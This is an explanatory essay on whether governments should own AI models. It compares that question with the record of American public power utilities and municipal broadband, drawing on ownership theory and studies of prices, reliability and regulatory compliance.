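# Publicly owned AI models and the record of municipal broadband and public power

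## What it means for a government to own an AI model

An AI model is publicly owned if a government body controls its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and can run, change or withdraw it, whether that body trained the model or adapted someone else's. Rio de Janeiro's city government has released its own model, while many other governments, including California's, buy access to private companies' models. People who want more public ownership usually cite the electric utilities that some American cities have run since the nineteenth century and the broadband networks that others have built more recently.

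More than 37% of Boston residents speak a language other than English at home, and a local law requires the city government to provide language access in the languages they speak most. One of these is Cape Verdean Creole, which has more than 40,000 speakers in greater Boston. Many city employees and residents rely on Google's free translation tools, which do not support Cape Verdean Creole, according to *What If Municipal Governments Built Their Own AI Models?*, an essay from the nonprofit research institute Data & Society.

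The city could ask Google to add the language, though San José's experience is discouraging. San José asked Google in 2023 how its translation service handles privacy and data, got no answer, and later founded the GovAI Coalition, a group of governments that puts such questions to vendors together. Boston could also pay a different vendor, or download a model that anyone may use, run it on the city's own computers, and perhaps train it further on local material. Training a model from scratch is almost certainly out of reach for this purpose. Data & Society estimates that Google's system needs upwards of 30,000 language pairs (a text and its translation) before it improves noticeably, and that local governments working together might manage 1,000. It recommends using those 1,000 to improve an existing translation system. That seems right, though the essay doesn't test the idea.

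### Weights, training and hosting

*Public AI* (2025), a white paper from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, divides a model into an architecture and a set of parameters. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which is now nearly always a design called the transformer. The parameters, usually called weights, are the numbers that the calculation uses. A small model has between a few million and a few billion of them, and a large one sometimes has hundreds of billions.

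Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict the next piece of a text, and uses the error to adjust every weight slightly. Good predictions take many rounds over a large amount of text, which makes training expensive. In 2024, xAI built a cluster of 100,000 specialised Nvidia chips to train its model Grok and doubled it by the end of the year, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars. Small models cost far less to train, and a developer can also derive one from a larger model, for instance by training it to reproduce the larger model's answers.

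A model fresh from this process continues text but is not a very useful assistant. Developers therefore move on to post-training, in which they train the model further on smaller, more carefully chosen material to change its behaviour or skills. The material might be people's judgements about which of two answers is better, worked problems, or, in Boston's case, pairs of Creole and English sentences. "Fine-tuning" usually means post-training for one task. Post-training is the stage of most interest to a city because it needs local data in modest quantities.

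Training a model produces a file. Someone then has to host it, which means running it on suitable computers and paying for the computation used to answer each question. When a city buys access from a vendor, the vendor hosts the model and the city never holds the file. When a developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it within the terms of its licence. Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones because their developers usually withhold the training data and details of the training process. *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), a journalist's essay republished by the World Economic Forum, compares this to publishing a building's blueprints without revealing where the materials came from.

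A city can download open model weights for free, but it still has to pay to run the model. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), open-weight models "often remain inert for most users" because few providers can host them, and research funders who sometimes pay for training seldom pay for running the result. Developers also tend to keep private the post-training data, connections to other software and system prompts that make a model useful in practice, so a city has to find or build its own.

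### Degrees of public control

A city's options differ in who can find out what the system does, who can alter it, and who can stop it.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying access from a vendor | The vendor. The city sees its own questions and the answers, plus whatever the contract obliges the vendor to disclose | The vendor, sometimes without the city's agreement. The city can change only its instructions and settings | Either side: the city can stop using the service, and the vendor can withdraw it |
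| Hosting an open-weight model | The city can examine the weights and log every answer. The training data usually stay secret | The city, within the licence. The original developer cannot alter the city's copy | The city, for its own copy |
| Modifying an open-weight model | The city, which also knows what it added in post-training. The original training data usually stay secret | The city, though it inherits whatever the first developer built in | The city, for its own version |
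| Training a model from scratch | The city, down to the training data, which it can publish | The city, at every stage, if it can pay for retraining | The city, unless it has published the weights, in which case other people's copies survive |
| Owning the computers underneath | The city can see what runs on them. Ownership reveals nothing about how a vendor trained a model | The city chooses which models run | The city. No cloud company can cut it off |

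Owning the computers is a separate decision from the others. A city can train its own model on rented machines, but then the owner of the machines can also shut the model down. A city can also own a data centre and use it to run a model that came from Google. Hosting an unmodified copy is a borderline case of public ownership, because the city can keep, alter or delete the model but has not yet shaped it.

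On these tests, the biggest gain comes from moving from buying to hosting. A vendor can replace or retire the model behind its service, while a downloaded file stays as it was. Training from scratch adds one important thing, knowledge of what went into the model, but it costs vastly more than any other option in the table. Singapore's national programme, AI Singapore, trained the earliest versions of its SEA-LION models from scratch, on permissively licensed data and at a fairly small scale. The recent ones are largely fine-tuned versions of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, as Schneier recounts with some disappointment in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. SEA-LION still counts as publicly owned because AI Singapore controls the weights it produces, but its makers know less about what went into the recent models.

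In practice, inspecting a model means testing it heavily, keeping records of what it does, and knowing what data shaped it, because nobody can read its billions of numbers and learn whether it will mistranslate an eviction notice. A city needs staff for all of that. Data & Society lists people to build the model, deploy it, keep evaluating it, and work with speakers of the language, which is why it wants cities to pool their money and staff.

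Where a cell lists a power as belonging to "the city", officials hold that power and may or may not share it with residents. A city can host its own model and keep the logs secret. Data & Society suggests a governing board for each language group, and the pilot would need the board's explicit approval at regular intervals to continue. That would let residents stop the pilot. The Bertelsmann white paper's "gradient of publicness" allows for the same gap between city and resident control. According to reframe[Tech], the foundation's technology project, the gradient places AI initiatives between fully private and fully public based on their accessibility, openness, governance and alignment with public goals. A model could therefore do well on openness and still be badly governed.

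### Owning a model and owning shares

In 2026 American politicians also debated public ownership of shares in AI companies, which is easy to confuse with public ownership of a model. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, paid in stock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), his bill would put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund under a seven-member commission. The government would get votes and board seats along with the shares, and the fund would make payments to the public as it grew. Companies or their shareholders might well challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

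President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. He told reporters in June that a partnership between the public and the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*), but the White House had published no details by July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was meanwhile floating the idea that leading AI companies should each give the government 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and adds that the government would then profit from helping the companies grow.

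A shareholder with 5% cannot inspect a model's weights, change them or switch the model off. It gets a share of the profits and a vote, but the other shareholders can outvote it. Sanders's version would bring the government closer to control, because with half the equity and seats on the board it could press a company to open up a model or alter it. But the company would still hold the weights, the fund would be federal, and Boston would have no more say than it has now over how a model handles Cape Verdean Creole. Britain's £500 million sovereign AI fund, which started in 2026, invests in start-ups, so it is also a form of shareholding rather than model ownership.

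Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, opposes all such shareholdings. In *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, Bloomberg (2026) argues that a government which both regulates companies and profits from them will favour some over others and help the biggest firms shut out smaller ones, and that taxpayers will end up paying for the bailouts. If AI companies pay too little, he says, Congress should fix the tax code. These are serious objections to a federal stake in OpenAI, but they have little to do with a city that runs a translation model, because the city earns no dividend and has no share price to protect. Bloomberg also fears that politicians with a stake in AI companies will distort the models' answers. That concern does apply to publicly run models, because a government that holds the weights could do this more easily, without having to persuade a company's board.

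### Public power and municipal broadband

Americans buy electricity from three main kinds of utility. An investor-owned utility is a private company with shareholders, usually a regulated local monopoly. A public power utility belongs to a city, district or state, and a city council or an independent board usually oversees it. A cooperative belongs to its customers. The *2026 Public Power Statistical Report*, from the public utilities' trade body, the American Public Power Association, counts 1,998 public power utilities in 2024, with 15.0% of the country's customers, and 174 investor-owned ones, with 66.2%. Public power reaches more than 55 million people, mostly in small places. The average public utility has under 13,000 customers, compared with about 646,000 for the average investor-owned one.

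Municipal broadband is internet service, or a fibre network, that a local government owns. The *Community Network Map* from Community Networks, a group that campaigns for such networks, shows 400 of them serving more than 700 communities, more than 200 of which have citywide publicly owned fibre. The group counted 130 networks in 2011, according to its *Our New Community Network Map Shows the Explosion of Publicly Owned Networks*, and its *Meet the Municipal Networks that Launched in 2025* lists seven new ones. The networks in these totals vary widely in size, from systems with hundreds of thousands of households to small-town networks that connect a few local businesses.

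Advocates of public AI understandably cite these examples. Some are more than a century old, and the bills look good. In 2024 the average household paid $123.78 a month to a public power utility and $139.42 to an investor-owned one. These are raw averages from the American Public Power Association, public power's trade body, and they don't adjust for advantages such as access to cheap federal hydropower. Its *Public Power Surveys* also describes the political attraction, which is that public utilities are accountable to the community and investor-owned ones to shareholders.

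The Public AI Network (2024), a loose coalition of researchers and policy people, applies the same reasoning to AI. It expects private AI companies to follow the path of search engines and app stores, which drew customers in, then let prices rise and quality slip once it was hard to leave. A public provider that always offered a decent service at low cost would limit how much private companies could raise prices or let quality slip. The coalition wants such systems to be open to everyone, answerable to the public, and permanent.

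The electric record supports public ownership, but it also supports public regulation of private companies. Two thirds of American electricity customers buy from private utilities that public commissions regulate. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from a Harvard research group, adopts a definition of public AI that includes both publicly owned computing, data and models and "public utility-style regulation of the private AI industry". Someone who admires how the country supplies electricity could reasonably want AI companies regulated this way without wanting the government to own AI models.

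The essay that the World Economic Forum republished is sympathetic to public AI but concludes that it has no good historical parallel. Governments have usually built infrastructure to fill a gap that private companies left, as when rural homes had no power lines. Private AI already reaches nearly everyone with an internet connection, often for free, so a public version would be more like a second railway beside the first. That seems right for a general-purpose chatbot that competes with the big companies' products, but wrong for Cape Verdean Creole, where the private service had left out 40,000 people. A city that stepped in there would be doing much the same as towns that provided electricity when the power company would not.

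### What the older record has to answer

Whether a city should want its own AI model depends on four questions, and the experience of public utilities and broadband networks is relevant to each, to varying degrees. One is accountability, meaning whether residents can find out what a system does, get its errors corrected, and remove or penalise the people responsible. Voters can vote out a city council that runs an electric utility badly, but they may be less likely to notice a bad model, because a slightly wrong translation is easier to miss than a blackout.

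Another is alignment with residents, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what residents say they want from it when asked through a fair procedure. Public power offers almost no guidance here, because people all want the same thing from electricity but different things from a model that answers questions about schools, benefits or policing. A council majority may also want something different from what most residents want.

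A publicly owned model also has to be affordable and good enough that people use it. The usual measure of quality is the capability lag, the number of months by which a model trails the best publicly available one on the same tests. Public utilities never faced the problem of lag in the same form, since a kilowatt-hour from a town's own plant is as good as any other.

The last question is whether the programme survives changes of government, budget cuts, lobbying and offers to buy it. The long record of public power is not entirely reassuring. The US Energy Information Administration's *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019) reports that the country had more than 3,000 municipal utilities by 1923. Then better generation and transmission made small plants uneconomical, and many cities sold their equipment and transferred their customers to investor-owned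 companies.

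## Theory: why public ownership might help or hurt

Large systems displaced small city power plants because they cost less, and the oldest economic argument for public ownership is also about cost. If a single supplier can serve a town most cheaply, the town will probably end up with only one, and residents may prefer to own it.

### One network is cheaper than two

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, running fibre past every home costs $3.6 million a year in loan repayments and upkeep, however many homes sign up. Each connected home costs another $10 a month to serve. A single network serving every home has to charge $40 a month to break even. If two companies each build a complete network and take half the homes, each has to charge $70 because it spreads the same $3.6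 million over 5,000 customers.

Two networks are also unlikely to last. Once the cables are in the ground, either company gains by adding a customer at any price above $10, so a price war can push both below $70 until one fails or they merge. The survivor can then charge as much as residents will pay. At $90 a month, it would collect $6 million a year more than its costs.

The town can avoid this by owning the network and charging $40, or by letting a private company own it while a regulator caps the price. Natural monopoly is a reason to do either, and doesn't obviously favour ownership. *Is public ownership or privatisation better?* (McGaughey, 2025) argues that it does. McGaughey, a law professor, calls property "accessible" if newcomers can get the land, money, materials or skills to start a rival business. Private ownership works better for accessible property, McGaughey argues, because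 competition disciplines the owner. Otherwise, McGaughey expects public ownership to give better results at lower cost, since a regulated private monopoly still pays investors profits that a public one could spend on the service.

The point about profit is overstated, because a city that builds a network has to pay interest to its lenders, and its taxpayers bear the risk of failure instead of shareholders. McGaughey's claim can still be tested. If it is right, public utilities should charge less than regulated private ones even after researchers adjust for tax exemptions and cheap federal power.

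### When a contract cannot describe good service

A city can also pay a company to run a service. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) works out when that is a mistake. It starts from the fact that a contract can cover the basics of a service but not everything that matters. A prison contract, for example, can specify meals and hours of training but little about how readily guards should use force.

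After the contract is signed, the manager of the service can put effort into two things that the contract neither requires nor forbids. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves *c(e)* but lowers quality by *b(e)*. Effort *i* on improving quality adds *β(i)*, net of the cost of providing the improvement. Public and private managers differ in whose permission they need to make these changes.

A private contractor controls the building and equipment, so it can cut costs without the government's permission and keep the whole saving. It earns nothing from improving quality unless the government agrees to pay more, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality, so the two sides bargain over the saving minus any harm to quality. The government can also replace the employee and keep using some of the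 employee's ideas, so the two sides split only a share *λ*, between 0 and 1, of the gain.

Managers add effort until the last dollar's worth earns them only a dollar. In the table, *c′*, *b′* and *β′* are the saving, harm and improvement from that last dollar's worth.

| | Effort on cutting costs stops when | Effort on quality stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | *c′ − b′* = 1 | *β′* = 1 |
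| Private contractor | *c′* = 1 | ½*β′* = 1 |
| Public employee | ½*λ*(*c′ − b′*) = 1 | ½*λβ′* = 1 |

The contractor ignores the harm from cutting costs, so it cuts them too much. It also does too little to improve quality because it gets only half the benefit. The public employee does too little to cut costs and too little to improve quality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs Boston's Creole translation service and could save $100,000 by paying fewer Creole speakers to check the output. The change would do $90,000 of harm to residents and take $30,000 of effort to reorganise the work. The company would go ahead because it would gain $70,000, even though the company and residents together would lose $20,000. A city employee running the service would need the city's approval, and the saving minus the harm would leave only $10,000 to share. That is less than the effort required,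 so the employee would not make the change.

Now suppose that an improvement worth $100,000 takes $30,000 of effort. The company gets half the value, $50,000, so it makes the improvement. If the city could keep half the value without the employee, they would bargain over only the other $50,000. The employee would get $25,000 for $30,000 of effort, and so would not make the improvement.

In this theory private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower. Public provision is better when the harm from cost cutting is almost as large as the savings, and either there is little room to improve quality or public employees have nearly as much reason to improve it as private contractors do. Hart and colleagues conclude that private companies should collect rubbish, because careless collection does little harm, and should build weapons, because a contract can specify how a weapon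 must perform. They would keep foreign policy in government, because policy changes often and the government would have to pay a contractor for each change.

They also make a fairly good case for public prisons, though the evidence is thin. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper. In a fifteen-month comparison in Tennessee, the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, but the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

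The case for public ownership is weaker when people can choose their supplier and judge quality, because a contractor that cuts corners loses customers. Hart and colleagues therefore favour private schools paid for with public vouchers, but are less sure about hospitals, since patients often can't tell whether they got good care.

McGaughey rejects the whole theory as lacking evidence, and points out that contractors have employees too. Hart and colleagues partly anticipated the point about employees, arguing that a company's owners and managers can still share a saving and ignore the harm. McGaughey's better objection is that a government can write its employees a contract with as much authority, reward and security as a contractor gets. In that case, a city can raise *λ*.

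For electricity, the two theories make opposite predictions. A regulator can measure prices and power cuts, so a contract or a rule can cover most of what customers care about. Under Hart and colleagues' theory, public utilities should therefore cost more to run without providing noticeably better service.

### Leaving, complaining and competing

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). An electricity customer can't leave without moving house, so they must rely almost entirely on voice. Public ownership strengthens voice by giving customers a vote on who runs the utility.

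Customers' ability to leave (exit) can weaken the pressure they exert by complaining (voice). Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept giving poor service despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had switched to lorries, and the government made up the lost revenue. Public ownership should therefore make the most difference where customers have no alternative, and the least where the most demanding ones can easily leave.

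A public supplier can also help people who never use it. In the invented town, suppose the private company charges $90 and the town builds a second network. The company cuts its price to $50, the town matches it, and each gets half the homes. The town's network now loses $1.2 million a year, while residents together save $4.8 million on their bills. The accounts of a public network are therefore a poor guide to whether it was worth building. The town might get the lower price just by threatening to build, without paying for a second set of cables. The threat could also discourage private companies from investing, an effect called crowding out that researchers have tried to measure for broadband.

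### How public ownership goes wrong

A private network that loses money every year closes or changes hands, but a city can cover the losses with money from taxes or its electricity customers. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue take less care over the original plan. If this theory is right, cities will have built some networks that no careful investor would have funded, and kept some of them open long after they failed.

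Officials may also run a utility to benefit its staff or their own supporters. Hart and colleagues argue that a politician who wants union votes keeps too much work in-house, where it is easier to hand out jobs and generous pay, while one who takes bribes privatises too much. A company will pay to win a contract it expects to profit from, but a public manager whom the next official can dismiss has much less to offer. Corruption can therefore be a reason for or against public ownership.

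A government that owns a utility may also end up regulating itself. An investor-owned utility answers to a commission that has no stake in it. When a city owns the utility, its council may set the price, spend the surplus and hear the complaints. Such a council would probably be slow to admit embarrassing mistakes.

These arguments do not settle which effect is larger. *Public versus Private Ownership*, a review of the debate, found the theoretical literature more ambiguous than the empirical studies about the merits of privatisation.

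### The case for public AI

Two groups of American writers have made the fullest case for applying these ideas to AI. In *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*, Nathan Sanders, Bruce Schneier and Norman Eisen (2024) begin with the fact that Microsoft, Google and Amazon control about two thirds of the world market for the cloud computing that developers use to train and run models. They expect AI from such a market to serve corporate interests. They argue that publicly developed models and computing could offer guarantees about availability, equitability and sustainability, and they want a federal agency to provide those models and that computing.

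Schneier, a security expert, presents public AI as a counterbalance to AI companies, not a replacement for them, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) accept that public bodies can also be corrupt, but argue that voters have at least some control over them.

The case for publicly owned AI is partly about giving the public a voice and partly about monopoly, and a city model helps more with the first. If Boston runs a downloaded model on machines rented from Amazon, the cloud market is as concentrated as before. The Berkman Klein Center's *How artificial intelligence can aid democracy* (2023) makes a modest proposal that is closer to what a city can do. It suggests that states and municipalities experiment first, starting from commercial or open models, with online town halls about local budgets as an easy first step.

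In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Sitaraman and Pascal want the federal government to own data centres, train its own models and hire many more technical staff. They argue that agencies that can build for themselves will judge vendors better, and that vendors who know this will have to offer better prices. The government would also depend less on people like Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine, and could work on unprofitable problems such as veterans' benefits.

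Some proposals also include utility-style rules for private AI companies. One rule would require chip makers, cloud providers and model developers to be separate companies, as American law once barred railways from owning the companies whose goods they carried. Another would require each of them to serve all customers on equal terms.

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that public AI is democratically accountable through Congress, the courts and the press. Because the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, they also want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) doubts that ownership brings democratic control. The post is about government shareholdings, but the doubt applies equally to models, because control by a few officials making technical decisions out of sight is bureaucratic rather than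 democratic. The post favors detailed regulation but acknowledges that legislators may not manage it without a crisis or two.

### How a model differs from a wire

| | Wire, pipe or cable | AI model | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a second one | Nearly as much as the first | Almost nothing to copy the weights | A city can own a model without paying for its training |
| Last mile (the final stretch to each home) | Someone has to build and maintain it | The resident's existing internet connection | The city controls no bottleneck |
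| Switching supplier | Hard or impossible | A resident opens another app | The city has no captive customers |
| Quality | Mostly standard and measurable | Varied, disputed and hard for users to check | Contracts leave more out |
| Useful life | Often decades | Much shorter, for both models and hardware | Less time to recover the cost |
| Where the supplier can be | On the local network | Anywhere | National rules have less grip |

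The natural monopoly argument for public ownership applies poorly to AI models. Training has an enormous fixed cost and copies are almost free, so one model for everyone should be cheaper than a hundred. But developers give some good models away, and any firm with suitable computers can then offer them. By McGaughey's test, hosting belongs in private hands because it is accessible, while the case for public ownership is stronger in training the most advanced models, where newcomers struggle to enter. Cities are in roughly the opposite position, since they can afford hosting but not that kind of training.

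Advocates can reply, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues, that free weights are not yet a service. That is a fair point, but the market for Cape Verdean Creole models is too small to attract suppliers, which is a different problem from monopoly. Free copying may make this problem worse. If Boston pays for a Creole model and publishes it, every other city with Creole speakers can use it, so each city has a reason to wait for another to go first. This favours funding the model through a state or a group of cities.

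The argument that public ownership gives residents a voice does little to support a general-purpose public chatbot, because residents can easily switch. Those who dislike it will open ChatGPT long before they go to a council meeting. The city also couldn't safely finance it with a revenue bond (a bond repaid from a project's own income), since the income could disappear within a week. Public ownership has much more to offer when the government uses the model on residents. If a city system translates someone's benefits letter, that person can't choose another city's translator, just as electricity customers can't choose another utility.

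The argument from incomplete contracts applies best to AI models. A vendor could move a city to a smaller, cheaper model without breaking its contract, and a resident who reads no English can't compare a model's translation with the original. A city may also keep changing its mind about how a model should answer, as governments do in foreign policy. But model quality is improving very fast, and the theory favours private companies where innovation matters most. Hosting an open-weight model avoids some of this difficulty, because a private developer does the innovating and the city controls how the model is used. A city that can write good tests into a contract, as armies do for weapons, has less need for public ownership.

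One city's AI model will not change the prices Google charges worldwide. It might help the city bargain with its own suppliers. If so, governments with a working model should get better terms than those without one.

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) responds to Sitaraman and Pascal by attacking the comparison between AI companies and utilities. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and previously spent years around government supercomputing. Utilities, he writes, are "geographically anchored to their consumers", whereas AI companies compete worldwide and can build wherever the rules suit them.

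This is a serious objection to regulating AI developers like utilities. It is a weaker objection to a city running its own model, because the city isn't trying to win a worldwide race and its residents stay where they are. Many city electric utilities generate no power and buy it wholesale to deliver over local wires. A city that adapts a model from California or China is in a similar position, but it lacks the guaranteed customers that the wires give a utility.

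Advocates can reply that if suppliers are abroad, a foreign government might cut off access, and a local copy is some insurance against that. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* predicts that people will choose by trust and cost once second-best models are good enough for most purposes. It also argues that Europeans would trust ChatGPT less if the American government owned part of OpenAI, so any trust that public ownership earns at home may not extend abroad.

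Lockwood thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle and calls the idea of affordable, mission-driven AI staff absurd, because competitive salaries would exceed the president's. Lockwood also warns that if Congress failed to pass a budget, a public data centre's expensive chips would sit idle for days or weeks, which no private owner would tolerate. Public budgets may therefore be too unreliable as well as too forgiving.

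The staffing problem is much smaller for a city that adapts a model than for a country that trains one. Lockwood's own example of success is the supercomputers that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation fund and contractors help build and run. It suggests that a city could also get around the problem by owning the weights and paying a company to host them. The contract would still not cover everything, but the weights cost almost nothing to copy, so the city could replace a bad host and give the new one the same model.

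## Statistical comparisons of public and private utilities

Electricity is a good test of these theories because Americans have bought it from public and private utilities for more than a century. McGaughey expects public utilities to charge less, subsidies aside. Hart and colleagues' theory implies that public utilities should cost more to run, and that any advantage they have should be in the parts of service that a contract can't specify.

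### Prices and outages in 2024

The American Public Power Association builds its annual comparison from the reports that utilities file with the Energy Information Administration.

| | Public power | Investor-owned | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average household rate, cents per kilowatt-hour | 14.3 | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| Rise in that rate, 2020 to 2024 | 11.7% | 27.2% | 14.4% |
| Hours without power per customer, leaving out major events such as hurricanes | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
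| Hours without power per customer, including major events | 2.8 | 9.2 | 12.1 |

Publicity for public power slightly overstates its price advantage. The association describes public customers' bills as 13% lower than those of investor-owned utilities, and the *2024 Average Revenue per Kilowatt-Hour Report* (2026) gives 17% for rates. Both percentages appear to have been calculated in the wrong direction. Investor-owned customers pay 13% more per month and 17% more per kilowatt-hour, so public customers pay 11% and 15% less. The household rates also leave out about three quarters of public utilities, which are small enough to file a shorter form. The association expects that full reporting would widen the gap, because small utilities have tended to charge less.

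Part of the price gap between public and private utilities comes from federal tax subsidies rather than differences in management. Cities can borrow at lower interest rates because investors pay no federal income tax on the interest from most municipal bonds, and city utilities pay no income tax themselves. *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation*, a 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation*, attributes public power's lower prices largely to these two advantages.

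Public utilities also have more hydropower. Dams produce 20% of the electricity they generate nationally and 56% on the Pacific coast, compared with 5.5% of all US electricity. Public utilities also buy more power from the federal agencies that sell the output of federal dams, and federal law gives public bodies and cooperatives priority in buying it.

Geography also affects the comparison, because a city utility usually serves a compact town with short lines. Customer-owned cooperatives have the longest outages, probably because their lines cross so much countryside. In California, investor-owned utilities charge households 35.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and public ones charge 21.0. One of the investor-owned utilities, PG&E, is spending $6 billion to bury 10,000 miles of power lines that could start wildfires. A city without thousands of miles of line in dry forest has no such expense. Legal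 Planet's *Can Public Ownership Fix Our Electricity Woes?* (2025) considers whether a public buyout would make California's electricity cheaper, cleaner and more reliable, and concludes that "it's complicated".

Comparing utilities within one state removes some of these differences. In July 2026 the municipal utility in Auburn, Indiana, charged a household $59.50 for 500 kilowatt-hours, while the cheapest of five investor-owned companies charged $89.26, according to the State of Indiana's *2026 Electric Residential Bill Survey* (2026). Industrial customers benefit less from public power. In 2024, Indiana's public utilities charged households 18% less than investor-owned ones did, but industrial customers 32% more. Public utilities charged industrial customers more than investor-owned ones did in 17 of the 44 states for which the association gives both figures.

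### Price and cost after adjustment

Peltzman (1971), in *Pricing in Public and Private Enterprises*, proposed that a city runs its electric utility to win votes. A private monopoly would set prices to maximize profit, but the city gives up some of that profit to cut prices where the cuts win the most votes. The city's prices also follow costs less closely. If shops become more expensive to serve, a private monopoly raises only their price, while the city raises prices somewhat for both shops and households.

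Needy (1980), in *Peltzman's Theory of Ownership Form*, a Federal Trade Commission working paper, reworked the theory and concluded that Peltzman's data strongly supported two of his seven predictions: that public prices are lower and that they follow costs less closely. The other five, which included smaller differences between customers' prices, had no clear support and did not follow from the model. Based on the lowest average price in each customer class, public utilities charged households 86% of the private price, shops and offices 84%, and industry 86%. The household figure is close to today's 85%, although the measures differ. Industry got the same discount as households, which does not fit well with the idea that public utilities offer the discount to win votes.

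These ratios are not adjusted for subsidies. Kwoka's *Governance Alternatives and Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry* (2002) adjusts for subsidies and each utility's costs, and still finds significantly lower prices at public utilities. This is the best evidence here for McGaughey's prediction.

Public utilities' price advantage may not hold in every period. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, by Kitchens and Jaworski, covers more than 15,000 local markets between 1935 and 1940, which accounted for nearly all the electricity that American households bought. Earlier work on large cities had found lower public prices. With small towns included, the difference was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. Kitchens and Jaworski think that private companies held their prices down because a town could buy them out. If so, public ownership may have lowered prices for many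 people who never had a public utility.

*The comparative advantage of public ownership* (Kwoka 2005) estimated how American utilities' costs vary with how much they produce and what they pay for labour, fuel and capital. Private utilities generated electricity more cheaply, while public ones generally had lower costs in distribution, which covers the local wires and customer service. Kwoka's explanation is that a contract or regulator can easily specify a kilowatt-hour but can't specify everything that matters about local service. Hart and colleagues use the same reasoning, but in their theory the private operator is always cheaper and only quality suffers, so the generation result fits their theory better than the distribution result does.

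Koh, Berg and Kenny found that public utilities had lower costs than private ones at low output and higher costs at high output. They attribute much of the small utilities' advantage to tax-exempt bonds. A city that builds a large public utility may therefore not get the low costs of small ones.

### Reliability

Huang and Kahn (2024), in *United States Electric Utility Adaptation to Natural Hazards and Green Power Mandates*, followed more than 500 utilities from 2013 to 2022. After adjusting for disasters, local house prices, state renewable energy rules, number of customers, region and year, they found that customers of investor-owned utilities spent about 2.2 times as long without power as customers of public utilities, and customers of cooperatives about 2.8 times as long. Customers of investor-owned utilities also had about 25% more interruptions than those of public utilities. Huang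 and Kahn suggest that residents can put more pressure on a local utility, and that a small local network is cheaper to upgrade. They don't adjust for the length of a utility's lines, so they can't separate the two explanations.

*Power to the People* (Boylan, 2016) examines how storms affected 241 investor-owned, 96 cooperative and 94 municipal utilities between 1999 and 2012. Although municipal utilities spent more on maintaining their local networks, storms significantly reduced electricity use in their areas but not in investor-owned areas. An earlier version (Boylan, 2014) reported that storm damage equal to 1% of residents' income cut municipal utilities' household sales by 1.85%. Boylan attributes the municipal utilities' results to inefficient management.

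Public utilities do seem to be more reliable in ordinary conditions, and short lines probably explain a good part of this. Whether they also cope better with storms is unclear. The two studies could both be right if small towns have fewer faults in an ordinary year but struggle after big storms because they have few repair crews. The 2024 figures don't support this explanation, since major events added 1.6 hours to the average outage time at public utilities and 6.9 hours at investor-owned ones. But a single year's figures depend heavily on where hurricanes land, whereas Boylan adjusted for the damage each storm did.

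### Obeying the law

When a government runs a service, another part of government usually has to enforce the rules on it. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether this works as well as regulating companies. They assume that a manager obeys a rule if that costs less than breaking it. Obeying is often harder for a public manager. For example, a new filter may need a rate increase, which elected officials must approve, while a private utility can usually recover the cost through a formal case before its state regulator.

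Public managers also face milder consequences for breaking the rule. A regulator can't threaten to close a city's water system, and if it fines the city, the residents it is supposed to protect will pay. Public bodies have political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of official rulings and court cases over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation. Konisky and Teodoro therefore expected public bodies to break the rules more often and regulators to punish them less.

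They tested this on two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used 3,102 power plants, 11% of them public, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them public, from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used the 4,277 water systems serving at least 10,000 people, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for earlier violations and enforcement, the state, the year, and the income, poverty, unemployment and racial make-up of the surrounding county. They also adjusted for whether a site was a major source of pollution in the air models, and for the system's size, age and water source in the water models.

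| Outcome | Public compared with similar private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Some penalty for a Clean Air Act breach | 1% less likely | No |
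| A fine for a Clean Air Act breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

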